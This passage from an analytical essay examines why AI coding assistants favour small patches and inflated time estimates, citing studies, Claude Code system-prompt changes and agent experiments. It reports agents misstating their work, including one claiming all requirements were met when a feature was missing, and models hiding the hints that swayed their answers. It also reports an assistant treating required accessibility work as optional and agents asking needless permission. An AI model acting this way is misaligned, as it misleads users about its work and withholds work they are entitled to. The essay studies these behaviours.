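Graders can also favour small changes explicitly. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a model inspect a codebase and write a checklist for judging patches to it. One of the checklist's four parts covers whether the edits are "minimal, local, and sufficient for the fix", and another penalises broad refactors. Option B could easily lose points on both. It could also gain some, since the checklists often caught patches that passed the tests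 but missed the root cause. Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of 16 attempts and left training on them to future work. Their checklist shows that a grader can include a preference for small edits, but not that any assistant learned from such a grader.

The evidence for human ratings is just as indirect. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists human preference among the kinds of reward in use. Developers in the study by Zhu and colleagues found smaller repairs easier to review, and paid raters may too, particularly if they have a few minutes for each answer and no stake in the codebase. A rater can check a 20-line patch quickly, but the problems caused by leaving eleven files broken appear months later. Ratings could plausibly favour A for these reasons, but confirming that would require the ratings, which the companies keep private.

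Length penalties, which reduce the reward for long outputs, are the most speculative possible cause. A large patch takes more tokens than a small one, so a penalty could discourage large patches. But the penalty would normally also apply to the model's reasoning and explanations, and a model could save far more tokens by shortening those.

### Models that advise small changes and make large ones

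If post-training had given models a general preference for small changes, their own patches ought to be small. Often they aren't.

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short Python functions and inserted one or two tiny bugs into each, so they knew the smallest possible fix. Many leading models repaired the bug but changed more code than the fix needed. In one case that needed only a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and inserted 60, mostly checks and conversions that no test required. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models' default is closer to producing a robust solution than to finding the smallest patch.

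Goel and colleagues examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models on full-sized projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. Most of the extra lines were tests and documentation, which many reviewers would welcome. For code alone the ratio was 0.86, so the fixes themselves were slightly smaller than the developers'.

These results make it unlikely that post-training strongly rewards small changes across the board, though it may still weakly favor keeping the fix itself small. Neither study measured advice, because someone had already decided what the agent should do. An assistant might learn to write patches mainly from rewards and to discuss options mainly from human text. It could then recommend a 20-line patch and write 80 lines to implement it. That would fit users' complaints about both lazy and over-built fixes, but nobody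 has tested this explanation.

Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to make minimal repairs. It did the same on kinds of bugs that were not in its training, and it kept its general coding ability. A company that wanted smaller patches could therefore get them this way.

### Would different training data change the habits?

The best available evidence on where a model's biases come from concerns biases other than these engineering habits. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the example instructions and answers that each model's developers had used for post-training. They trained each model on its own set and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds, then scored the results on 32 cognitive biases. To measure anchoring, for instance, they asked how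 much of a budget to allocate, with and without first mentioning a figure of 74%, and compared the answers.

Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues also found this pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

This is limited evidence that the size and effort heuristics come from pretraining. The models are small and old, and their post-training used example answers rather than rewards for passing tests. Post-training also changed individual biases a great deal. On one measure of whether a believable conclusion sways a model's judgement of an argument, T5 went from -0.03 before post-training to 0.50 after it, while OLMo went from 0.04 to -0.32. Pretraining may have determined the direction of each model's shift, but neither model showed much of the bias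 until after post-training.

Researchers could test the habits directly with a similar experiment, in which they train each of two pretrained models on the other's coding data and compare how often the resulting models choose the smaller option. A simpler test would be to give a model the same engineering questions before and after post-training. If it already favours the 20-line patch before post-training, rewards can't be the original cause. Running the finished model without its harness would also help rule out another possible cause, the built-in instructions in some assistants to write minimal code.

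The growing share of training text that comes from agents offers a natural test of the pretraining explanation. If the effort heuristic comes from text about human work, a model trained on enough text about agent work should start giving shorter estimates. Developers already train models on transcripts of agents at work. For example, *R2E-Gym* (2025) collected 3,321 successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trained smaller models to imitate them.

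The effect of training on agent transcripts will depend on what they contain. A transcript with timestamps can show that an agent changed twelve files in nine minutes. Without timestamps, it shows only the order of events, and it may include an older model's remark that the job would take several days. A new model trained on that transcript would learn to make the same remark, and the habit would pass from one generation of models to the next with no human involved.

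The newest models forecast their own time better, as we would expect from the shift in training text. But the choice of tasks or deliberate training on timing could also explain the improvement, and we can't tell these causes apart from the published results. Those results also cover only time estimates, not which option a model recommends. A model could learn that the shared module takes nine minutes and still recommend the 20-line patch, because it learned that preference from people for whom the module took several days longer.

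## What do the assistants' built-in instructions say about time and size?

Companies can also shape these habits after training through the system prompt, the instructions sent with every request. For at least part of the past year, Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Code forbade time estimates and asked for the simplest change that would do the job. When a user complains that Claude Code keeps picking the small option, it may be following that second instruction.

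Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat apps but not the one for Claude Code, an omission that Willison (2026) regrets in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. Outsiders know the text because users have recorded what the program sends or extracted it from the program's code. *Claude Code System Prompts*, a list that the developer-tool maker Piebald keeps up to date, describes more than 500 separate pieces of text, many of which the program includes only under certain settings. If two recordings differ, Anthropic may have changed the text, or the settings may just have been different.

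### A ban on timelines next to a request for minimal changes

*Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces the prompt that Claude Code sent to Sonnet 4.5 on 9 December 2025. Under the heading "Planning without timelines", Anthropic tells the model to plan in concrete steps without time estimates and to let users decide the schedule. It gives two examples of phrases to avoid, "this will take 2-3 weeks" and "we can do this later". The second phrase postpones work, so Anthropic apparently wanted to prevent that as well as time estimates.

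The prompt has no matching rule against line counts, and its rules under "Avoid over-engineering" all favor smaller changes. The model should change only what the user requested or what is clearly necessary. It should not clean up the code around a bug fix or write helper functions for one-time operations. It is told to use the minimum complexity needed for the current task, and that "three similar lines of code is better than a premature abstraction". Elsewhere, Anthropic tells the model always to prefer editing an existing file to creating a new one.

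These rules don't forbid the shared date-parsing module. Twelve files would use it, so it isn't a helper for a one-time operation, and it isn't premature when twelve copies already have the same bug. But the module needs a new file, the user may have mentioned only one wrong date, and the rules don't include an instruction to remove duplicated code. A model that follows the rules' overall emphasis would lean toward option A, while one that follows them literally might correct all twelve copies where they are, which leaves twelve copies to maintain.

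### How the wording about time changed

chigkim (2026), in *Claude-Code System Prompt*, recorded the same section on timelines on 15 January 2026, along with an instruction for when the model presents options to the user. It should "focus on what each option involves, not how long it takes". The December recording lacks this sentence, but it came from the extension for the code editor VS Code, so the sentence may not have been new.

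This instruction fits the date-parsing example exactly, but banning time estimates could lead the assistant to rely more on size. If it can't write that the module will take several days, the easiest way to describe the work is to mention twelve files and 600 lines. Nobody has tested whether the ban has this effect.

By 20 February, Anthropic had broadened the ban. *Claude Code*, a page documenting version 2.1.50 of the program, lists it under "No Time Estimates". The model was now told never to predict how long a task would take, whether the work was its own or part of a user's project, so the ban covered both meanings of "several days", the agent's time and the human developer's. Anthropic had also added "this is a quick fix" to the list of phrases to avoid, so labelling option A "quick" would have broken the rule. The instructions still included the rules about minimal changes.

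*Doing Tasks* reproduces milder wording from spring 2026, with "Avoid giving time estimates or predictions" where the February text had "never". The same passage tells the model that it often lets users complete ambitious tasks that would otherwise take too long, and that it should defer to the user on whether a task is too large to attempt. The deferral instruction comes closest to a rule against judging work by its size, but it concerns whether to attempt a task, and in the date-parsing case the assistant is willing to do either option.

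The ban on time estimates may have disappeared by summer. Piebald's list for version 2.1.186, dated 22 June, has no entry about time estimates among the parts of the main system prompt, though it still has one against adding features or refactoring beyond the request. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have merged the ban into another entry. The list also has no separate entry about early abstractions, yet Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, written around the middle of 2026, found "don't add abstractions" still in the prompt for two of Anthropic's models.

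This uncertainty makes users' complaints harder to interpret. In August, Eivind Kjosbakken reported that Claude Code had estimated three to four weeks for a one-day job. The model may have failed to follow a ban on time estimates, or the ban may have already been removed.

### Why Anthropic asked for small changes

The rules address a real problem, the over-building that the Cursor team and murkt complained about. Someone has to review and maintain every unrequested setting and every check for an error that can't happen.

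In July 2026, Anthropic said its strict rules were meant to prevent worst cases, such as an agent deleting files. Its main example was a rule against writing comments in code by default. Anthropic knew the rule would be wrong for some requests, since very complex code may need long comments, but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. The minimal-change rules look like the same kind of tradeoff. They restrain a model that tends to do too much, but they give bad guidance when the larger change is the right one.

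Newer models still seem to need some restraint. *A New Tier Appeared Above Opus* (2026), a blog post about Fable 5, describes Anthropic's official prompting guide for the model as mostly advice on getting it to do less.

### A count of instructions and one pair of physics engines

On 2 April 2026, roman01la counted 15 to 20 places where Claude Code's instructions told the model to be minimal, against three or four where they told it to be thorough. The count combines instructions about code with instructions about the length of the model's messages. Of the eleven passages that roman01la rewrote to correct the balance, at least four are about message length. One of these, a preference for one sentence over three, explicitly exempts code. A model could follow all four and still write the 600-line module. The number of instructions is also a poor measure of their influence, because one emphatic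 sentence may outweigh several mild ones.

To test whether the rewriting mattered, roman01la gave Claude Code the same job with the original instructions and with the rewritten ones. The job was to port Box2D, a physics engine of about 30,000 lines of C, to JavaScript and add a working demo.

| | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,419 | 1,885 |
| Files | 7 | 2 |
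| Finding objects that might collide | checks every pair | searches a tree of bounding boxes, as Box2D does |
| Smaller steps within each time step, for stability | none | 4 |
| Soft contacts, which give slightly under pressure | no | yes |
| Constants taken from Box2D | 2 | 10 |

The method of finding collisions matters most in practice. Checking every pair is fine for a small demo, but a scene with 1,000 objects has 499,500 pairs, and the tree lets the program skip most of them. The user had asked for a port of Box2D, and the second program is much closer to one. The first is a generic physics engine, though roman01la credits it with a clean structure in separate modules. Both are far shorter than the original, which has 30,000 lines.

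The comparison proves little because each set of instructions was run only once. A model can choose different designs when given the same prompt twice, so two runs with the original instructions might have differed just as much. The person who judged the results had also written the new instructions to stop corner-cutting. Still, the comparison shows why line counts can mislead. The extra 466 lines are worth having because of what they do, but someone who saw only the totals might have preferred the shorter program.

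### Forty pull requests with and without rules for small changes

*Karpathy skills on OpenClaw* (Zhenylenko, 2026) reports a larger test by Augment Code, which sells a coding agent called Auggie. The company added about 2,500 characters of rules to a project's instruction file. The rules, inspired by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, were to think before coding, write the minimum code, leave neighbouring code alone and work toward a goal the agent could verify.

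The tasks were 40 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from a project called OpenClaw. Each involved 100 to 300 lines, not counting tests. Auggie and Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and Codex ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each agent did the tasks with the existing 18,000-character instruction file and with the longer one, in six runs per configuration. A language model then scored the code on a scale from -1 to 1.

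| Change after adding the rules | Auggie | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | -3% | -7% | -7% |
| Tool calls | -3% | -8% | -6% |
| Cost | -3% | -10% | -8% |
| Overall quality score | 0.00 | -0.07 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | -0.01 | -0.07 | -0.02 |
| Completeness | -0.02 | -0.06 | +0.01 |
| Code reuse | 0.00 | -0.05 | +0.02 |
| Avoiding unrequested documentation | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |

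All three agents became cheaper and faster, mainly because they searched less and read fewer files. They also wrote less unrequested documentation, which was the purpose of the rules. Auggie's and Codex's code stayed about as good as before. Claude Code's code got worse, and Zhenylenko compares the drop to switching from Opus to the smaller Sonnet model. Claude Code also touched about 5% fewer files per task.

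Since Auggie and Claude Code used the same model, the difference between them can't come from the model's weights. Zhenylenko suggests that Claude Code's prompt was already so restrictive that further restrictions kept the agent from exploring enough, while in Codex the rules added useful structure. That would fit the many instructions in Claude Code's prompt to keep changes minimal. But Zhenylenko also says that Auggie's prompt already contained similar restrictions, and Auggie's score didn't fall. So the existing restrictions alone don't explain the difference. It might also depend on how strict each prompt is or how each harness organises the work.

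The test has other limits. The company was comparing its own product with two competitors, it chose the 40 tasks by hand, and the article gives no margin of error for the quality scores. On a second project, whose instruction file already overlapped heavily with the new rules, the rules made no statistically significant difference. Each pull request had also already settled what to build, so the test measured only how instructions to stay small affect the code an agent writes. The effect of those instructions on which option an agent recommends could be larger or smaller.

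### Limits on words and on effort

An instruction can affect engineering work without mentioning the size of a change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after weeks of complaints, attributes the problems to three changes the company had made.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no harm. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

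Limiting how much the model writes to the user also made its coding slightly worse. Such a limit could plausibly distort advice too, because "20 lines, quick" fits easily into 100 words, while explaining why eleven other files will still misread dates takes more of them. Anthropic has not reported testing this, or testing what happens when only the minimal-change rules are removed.

The other two changes were a new default setting and a bug, not instructions. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium, after finding in its own tests that medium was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users said the program felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made the program discard the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, so the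 model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices.

When murkt complained about the two-line fix on 6 April, the default effort was still medium and the bug was still active. Four days earlier, roman01la had found "Try the simplest approach first" in the prompt. The 100-word limit can't have contributed, because Anthropic hadn't introduced it yet.

### Removing most of the prompt

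By July, Anthropic had concluded that it was constraining Claude Code too much. It removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Staff reading records of their own sessions had found requests in which the system prompt, the user's message and other instructions contradicted one another. For example, a request might include one instruction to add documentation as appropriate and another not to add comments. According to Anthropic, Claude usually works out what the user wants but has to think harder. A user's instruction to ignore size would conflict in the same way with a system prompt instruction to do the minimum.

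The company replaced its rules about comments with an instruction to write code that reads like the code around it. It now advises users to use most of their own instruction files to describe unusual features of the project that the model couldn't discover by inspecting it.

Product Compass measured the cut independently. The prompt for Opus 4.8 went from 2,686 words to 830, a 69% reduction, or to 514 with the memory feature turned off, an 81% reduction. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received a full prompt of 2,094 words. Switching from Opus to Sonnet in Claude Code therefore changes the instructions as well as the model. If Sonnet then recommends the 20-line patch and Opus the shared module, the difference in prompts could be the reason.

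Removing the old rules made no measurable difference in Anthropic's coding evaluations, but coding evaluations mostly check whether the code works, so they could miss a change in design. Anthropic hasn't reported whether the new prompt changes what its models recommend.

Newer models may also follow rules that their prompts no longer state. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compared the prompt before and after a September 2025 update that shortened it from 188 lines to 169, and suggested that Anthropic had dropped some corrective instructions because the new model had learned the behaviour in training. If Anthropic did the same with its preference for minimal changes, the newest models would still have that preference without an instruction in the prompt.

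## Do the figures decide a recommendation or only accompany it?

The line counts in the date-parsing example may have decided the recommendation, in which case reversing them would reverse it. Or the assistant may have favoured the patch for other reasons, such as a habit of editing the file the user mentioned, and added the line counts because programmers accept them as justification. Both explanations can also be partly true. If the assistant picks A eight times in ten with these figures and five times in ten with them reversed, size influences the choice but doesn't fully determine it.

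Whether the figures decide a recommendation or only accompany it affects what the user should do next. If they decide it, correcting them should help, so the user could tell the assistant, for instance, that an agent can write the module in nine minutes. If they only accompany it, the assistant may accept the correction and recommend A again for a new reason.

### Why asking the assistant doesn't settle it

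Some users ask the model why it made a recommendation, as the developer did in O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*. But the model's explanation is also predicted text, so even a plausible reason may not be the one that led to the recommendation.

For the 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

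In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the rate at which models acknowledged them ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what the user of a coding assistant mostly reads. These rates are rough, because three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Their meaning is also disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, and the reasons it does include may still have shaped the answer.

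Hint experiments look for influences that a model fails to mention. Line counts also raise the opposite concern, because the assistant readily mentions them but may not have used them to decide. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a design that can detect both errors. They asked four fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini, to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In the software version, each option was rated low, medium or high for capability, ease of adoption, reliability and maintainability, and the goal was the best five-year result for a small team.

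From 4,800 answers per model, setting and subject, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each attribute carried:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is how much A beats B on one attribute, from -2 to 2, and each β is that attribute's weight. The likely driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice. The equation predicted 80% of new choices in the software version, but the attribute the models named matched the likely driver only 55.9% of the time (61.0% across all subjects).

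In some of these mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally to the choice. But Freedman and Toni took 314 mismatches and removed one attribute at a time from the options. Removing the attribute that had probably driven the model's choice changed that choice in 59.2% of them, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. The stated reasons therefore had some influence, though usually less than the unstated ones. None of the attributes was size or time. Adding lines of code as a fifth attribute and estimating its β would measure the size heuristic directly.

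A model can also give plausible reasons for a decision without mentioning a preference that influenced it. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications and looked for details that changed a model's decisions but were missing from its stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt an insurmountable concern in one and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. The label "low-risk" in the date-parsing example could also reflect an unstated preference. However, most of the details flagged in one model also swayed the other models, which cited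 them openly.

### Numbers that should not matter

Anchoring is the tendency of a number someone has just seen to pull their later estimate toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) found this effect in programmers. They were shown either a low or a high number before estimating how many lines of code they write per hour, and the two groups' estimates differed by about 350%.

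Language models show anchoring too. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) put the total of two dice before a shoplifting case, and changing the total changed the sentence that an AI decision model gave the thief. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on management decisions with and without a biasing detail. Of six human biases, only anchoring appeared in the same direction as in people, and the effect was large. More reasoning did not reliably reduce it. This conflicts somewhat with *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which found that reasoning was the best of several remedies, though none removed the effect. Kraishan used only five anchoring scenarios, so the choice of scenarios may explain the disagreement.

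*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that anchors affect a model's answer mainly when the model has no strong preference among the possible answers. If line counts act as anchors, they should matter most when two options are about equally good.

Unlike a dice total, a line count is something an engineer can have good reasons to care about. Models also don't always favour less code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that lengthening an incorrect program with meaningless additions could lead a model to judge it correct.

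### Software dilemmas with a "quick fix"

*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to the date-parsing case. The researchers wrote pairs of software dilemmas and used models to expand the set to about 2,400 pairs. Each pair contains two versions of a dilemma with two options. Both versions give the same facts, but one adds wording that nudges the reader toward the worse option. A logic program checked that the wording did not change the correct answer. The researchers then counted how often each of six models answered the two versions differently.

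One group of dilemmas tests the preference for a small immediate benefit over a larger later one. In an original example, a developer can apply a quick fix that will hinder later work, and the neutral version leaves out how quick or easy the fix is. Answers changed more often in this group than in any other except dilemmas that revealed how a past decision had turned out, where they changed 35.3% of the time on average. Depending on the model, 87% to 99% of the explanations explicitly endorsed the preference for the immediate benefit. So when an assistant says it prefers a fix because it is quick, the quickness may well have influenced its choice.

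Numbers had much less effect. In the anchoring dilemmas, one of which was modelled on estimating how long a new implementation would take, they changed the answer only 5.9% of the time. Some of those changes could be chance, because the researchers kept any dilemma on which a model gave the same answer in at least four of five runs.

The six models were small or cheap ones, such as GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and stronger models may behave differently. Besides describing speed, the "quick fix" wording could suggest that the developer already preferred the fix, and a model might have gone along with that preference rather than weighed the time.

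### The same task with and without a deadline

Users can also bring time into a request by setting a deadline. In the experiment *Claude Code in a Crunch*, published on 24 April, subaud (2026) asked Claude Code to write three small programs: a URL shortener, a parser for tables in the Markdown text format, and a rate limiter, which restricts how often someone can use a service. subaud told the agent to take its time and build the program well in one prompt, and in the other that the work was urgent, with a customer demonstration the next morning. subaud ran each prompt twice for each program, and added two runs of the URL shortener with both the deadline and four rules about quality, for 14 programs in all.

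The agents estimated 25 to 45 minutes and took between 63 seconds and 12 minutes. A second agent compared the programs without knowing which prompt had produced them, and it found more serious bugs in the deadline version every time. One deadline version of the table parser lacked a required feature, although the agent that wrote it had reported meeting all six requirements. For the URL shortener, the deadline versions scored 5.5 out of 10 in both runs, and the unhurried ones scored 9 and 8. With the quality rules added, the scores were 7.75 and 8.75.

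Six deadline programs is a very small sample, and only the unhurried prompt asked the agent to build the program well, so the two prompts differed in more than urgency. subaud soon ran a larger version, *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency*, with 144 programs by Claude Sonnet and 24 by the stronger Opus. The reviewing agent again did not know which prompt had produced which program.

| Average score out of 10 | No rush | Deadline |
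|---|---|---|
| URL shortener, Sonnet | 7.39 | 7.42 |
| Table parser, Sonnet | 7.60 | 6.67 |
| Table parser, Opus | 8.25 | 7.31 |
| Rate limiter, Sonnet | 7.75 | 8.22 |

The deadline made the program worse only for the table parser. Rate limiters written under a deadline scored higher, perhaps because the agents left out complexity that nobody had requested. So the first experiment's finding that a deadline made every program worse did not replicate.

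The time estimates changed with the wording of the prompt. Agents with a deadline predicted 8 to 15 minutes and agents with unlimited time predicted 25 to 45, but both took roughly 100 to 200 seconds. An estimate that changes this much for the same work is a poor basis for choosing between options. Neither experiment shows whether agents choose based on these estimates, since each agent had only one program to write and no options to compare.

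### Swapping the numbers

A direct test would keep two options fixed and swap only their stated sizes. In half of the runs the prompt says that A changes 20 lines and B 600, and in the other half that A changes 600 and B 20. The influence of the figures is then:

effect = share choosing A when A has the smaller figure − share choosing A when A has the larger figure

If the model picks A in 80 of 100 runs with the smaller figure and in 30 of 100 with the larger one, the effect is 50 percentage points. Counting changed answers instead would mislead, because a model's answers vary from run to run. A model that picks A 80% of the time regardless of the figures will still give different answers in 32% of paired runs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The order of the options should also vary, since *Bias in the Loop* (2026) found that irrelevant cues can make a model that judges code favor whichever option is in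 a particular position.

This test would work better with two designs, either of which could plausibly be the larger, than with the date-parsing options. Two ways of storing a program's settings would do. If the date-parsing figures were swapped, a patch to one file would take 600 lines and a module for twelve files would take 20, and a model might reasonably treat the figures as a mistake. Hours need a separate swap with the line counts held constant, because a model given only the line counts may infer the hours from them.

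The researcher would then repeat everything with the same figures in the prompt, adding an instruction not to weigh size or time. Without that instruction, some effect of the figures on the recommendation could be good judgement, since a larger change does take longer to review. If the figures still reliably affect the recommendation after the instruction is added, the assistant is failing to follow it.

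| Effect without the prohibition | Effect with the prohibition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | The figures decided, and the prohibition works |
| Large | Large | The figures decide despite the prohibition, even if the answer no longer mentions them |
| Near zero | Near zero | The stated figures only accompany the choice |
| Near zero | Large | The prohibition itself makes the figures matter |

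The third result would not rule out the size heuristic. The model might ignore the stated figures and judge size from the description, so that a mention of twelve files would be enough to make it less likely to recommend an option. Testing this requires varying how large the options sound while keeping their merits the same, which is harder.

Assistants also usually produce the figures themselves. To test whether those figures affect the recommendation, a researcher could stop an answer just after the estimates, change "several days" to "ten minutes", and let the model continue. Tamera Lanham and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of Claude models in 2023. Young reports that the effect on the final answer varied substantially from task to task.

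No published experiment appears to have swapped line counts or hours in this way. The closest work to the prohibition half of the test is a follow-up by Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*. Telling the models to make sure that no cognitive bias influenced their reasoning reduced the share of changed answers from 12.9% to 10.3%, but the drop was not statistically significant for any single bias. That warning was general, and a prohibition that names lines and hours might do better. Sovrano and colleagues estimate that rerunning their full set of experiments on one frontier model would cost roughly $3,000 to $8,000, so most research groups should be able to afford a swap test with a few hundred pairs of options.

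## How do these habits change engineering advice?

A wrong estimate changes a recommendation only if it reverses the order of the options. In the date-parsing case, whether it does depends on whose time the assistant counts and whether it includes the work people still have to do after the code is written.

### The cost of the shared module

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human developer would need half a day for the patch (A) and five days for the shared module (B). B therefore takes 4.5 days longer, but it avoids later work. Under A, customers will keep reporting wrong dates from the other eleven files, and someone will have to trace and fix each one. If that work takes three days, A still takes 1.5 days less overall.

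Now suppose an agent writes the code, taking one minute for the patch and nine for the module, and a person spends an extra hour and a half reviewing the larger change. B takes 1 hour 38 minutes more than A and still saves 3 days, so it is clearly the better choice.

Migration testing could change the answer again. The customers' old records may contain dates that the faulty code wrote, in which case staff have to check that the new module handles them before anyone can switch over. If this testing takes four days, A is again the better choice.

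| B compared with A | Human writes the code | Agent writes the code | Agent writes the code, staff test the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra implementation time | 4.5 days | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Extra human review | included above | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Migration testing | none | none | 4 days |
| Later maintenance saved | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Net saving from B, in eight-hour days | -1.5 | +2.8 | -1.2 |
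| Better option | A | B | A |

In every column, it makes sense to weigh the work an option takes against what it saves. The assistant goes wrong by counting five days of a developer's work when an agent will write the code.

The answer would be the same even if eight minutes were far too low. On the AgentTime tasks, Fable 5's estimates of human time were roughly twelve times what the agent needed. At that ratio, 4.5 days of human work would take an agent three hours, and B would still take only 4.5 hours and save 24. The saving is less certain, because an agent could also write the eleven later patches. But people would still have to handle the complaints and review the fixes, and B is still the better choice if that takes them more than about nine minutes per file.

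In *AI should help us produce better code*, Willison recommends giving agents jobs like Option B, which are simple in concept but time-consuming. Other examples are merging duplicated functions and changing an interface used in dozens of places. Teams used to skip such jobs and live with the duplication. Willison now has agents do them in the background, then reviews the result and throws it away if it's bad.

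The human hours are harder to reduce. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading program that Weber built in three working days without writing any code by hand. Checking the program became the bottleneck, even though Weber was also its user and knew the subject well enough to judge each result immediately. In the most severe incident, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests had passed without catching the problem, and a person noticed it on the screen. The paper covers a few projects, but it suggests that an assistant would also give bad advice if it estimated nine minutes for the module and left out the human hours.

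### Local patches, needless phases and early stops

Users often complain that an assistant proposes a local patch when the program needs a deeper fix. Researchers have seen agents do this too. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks that no agent had solved, even though the correct fixes were short. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they treated a symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how far the fix should reach. In one case, a saved figure's resolution doubled each time a program loaded it. An agent adjusted the scaling in four files that display figures, whereas the developers had changed three lines in the code that saves them. The correct fix was the smaller one, so a preference for small changes can't explain that failure.

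Agents also create duplication like that in the date-parsing program. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 chains of about five related tasks in existing Python projects. After the first task, 13.8% of the chains contained a function that repeated most of an existing one's logic. By the fifth, 50.8% did, while test results barely changed. The agents read nearly all of their own earlier functions that they could have reused, but the share they reused fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) warns that a developer may later fix a bug in the original function and miss the copy. Calling an existing function usually takes fewer lines than rewriting it, so a simple preference for less code doesn't explain the duplication either.

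Other complaints concern time. An agent might plan to write the shared module in one phase, convert six files in a second, and convert the other six in a third. These stopping points would help a developer who needed a week, but not an agent that needs nine minutes. If the agent stops after the second phase, half the program reads dates one way and half the other. Phases are useful if someone will test or release the work after each one, but a mistaken estimate that the work will take a week doesn't justify them.

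The agent may also stop after a phase because it expects the rest to take days, although the research mostly finds agents stopping too late. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave agents repair tasks with obstacles that only outside help could remove. In nearly all the runs that needed help, the agents collected enough evidence to know it, but in a third they kept going until they had used up their budget. *Termination Lag* (2026) likewise reports that agents solve tasks early but keep working. The agents in these studies had a fixed goal, however. When a user asks for "better date handling", the agent has to decide how much work that includes, and an inflated time estimate could affect its decision more.

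An agent may ask whether to continue instead of stopping. If the user is in a meeting, a nine-minute job can then take two hours. Whether the question is worth asking depends on what the answer could change. The answer to "Do any of your suppliers write the month first?" could change the code, but if the agent asks "This will take several days, shall I go on?", the user has to decide based on a bad time estimate. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 requests that involved choosing a tool. In 136 cases it asked a clarifying question instead of making an identifiable choice, and in 68 it asked for permission. Some of the questions were clearly useful, such as how many background jobs the user expected to run.

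An assistant can also treat required work as optional. In *LLM biased against accessible code (Claude Code issue #56079)*, a user called EstiShay reported that Claude Code did this with accessibility fixes, even though the project's rules required at least level AA of WCAG 2.2, a standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The model reviewed code for accessibility well, so it apparently knew what the standard required. EstiShay attributes the behavior to a pursuit of coding speed, but this relies on one user's report and the model's own explanation, which is poor evidence of a cause.

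Whatever the cause, it is a mistake to treat a requirement as a benefit to weigh against the work it takes. If a contract obliged the company to read every customer's dates correctly, option A would be incomplete however quick it was, and deferring the other eleven files to a later release would not change that.

### Would overpricing hurt large tasks most?

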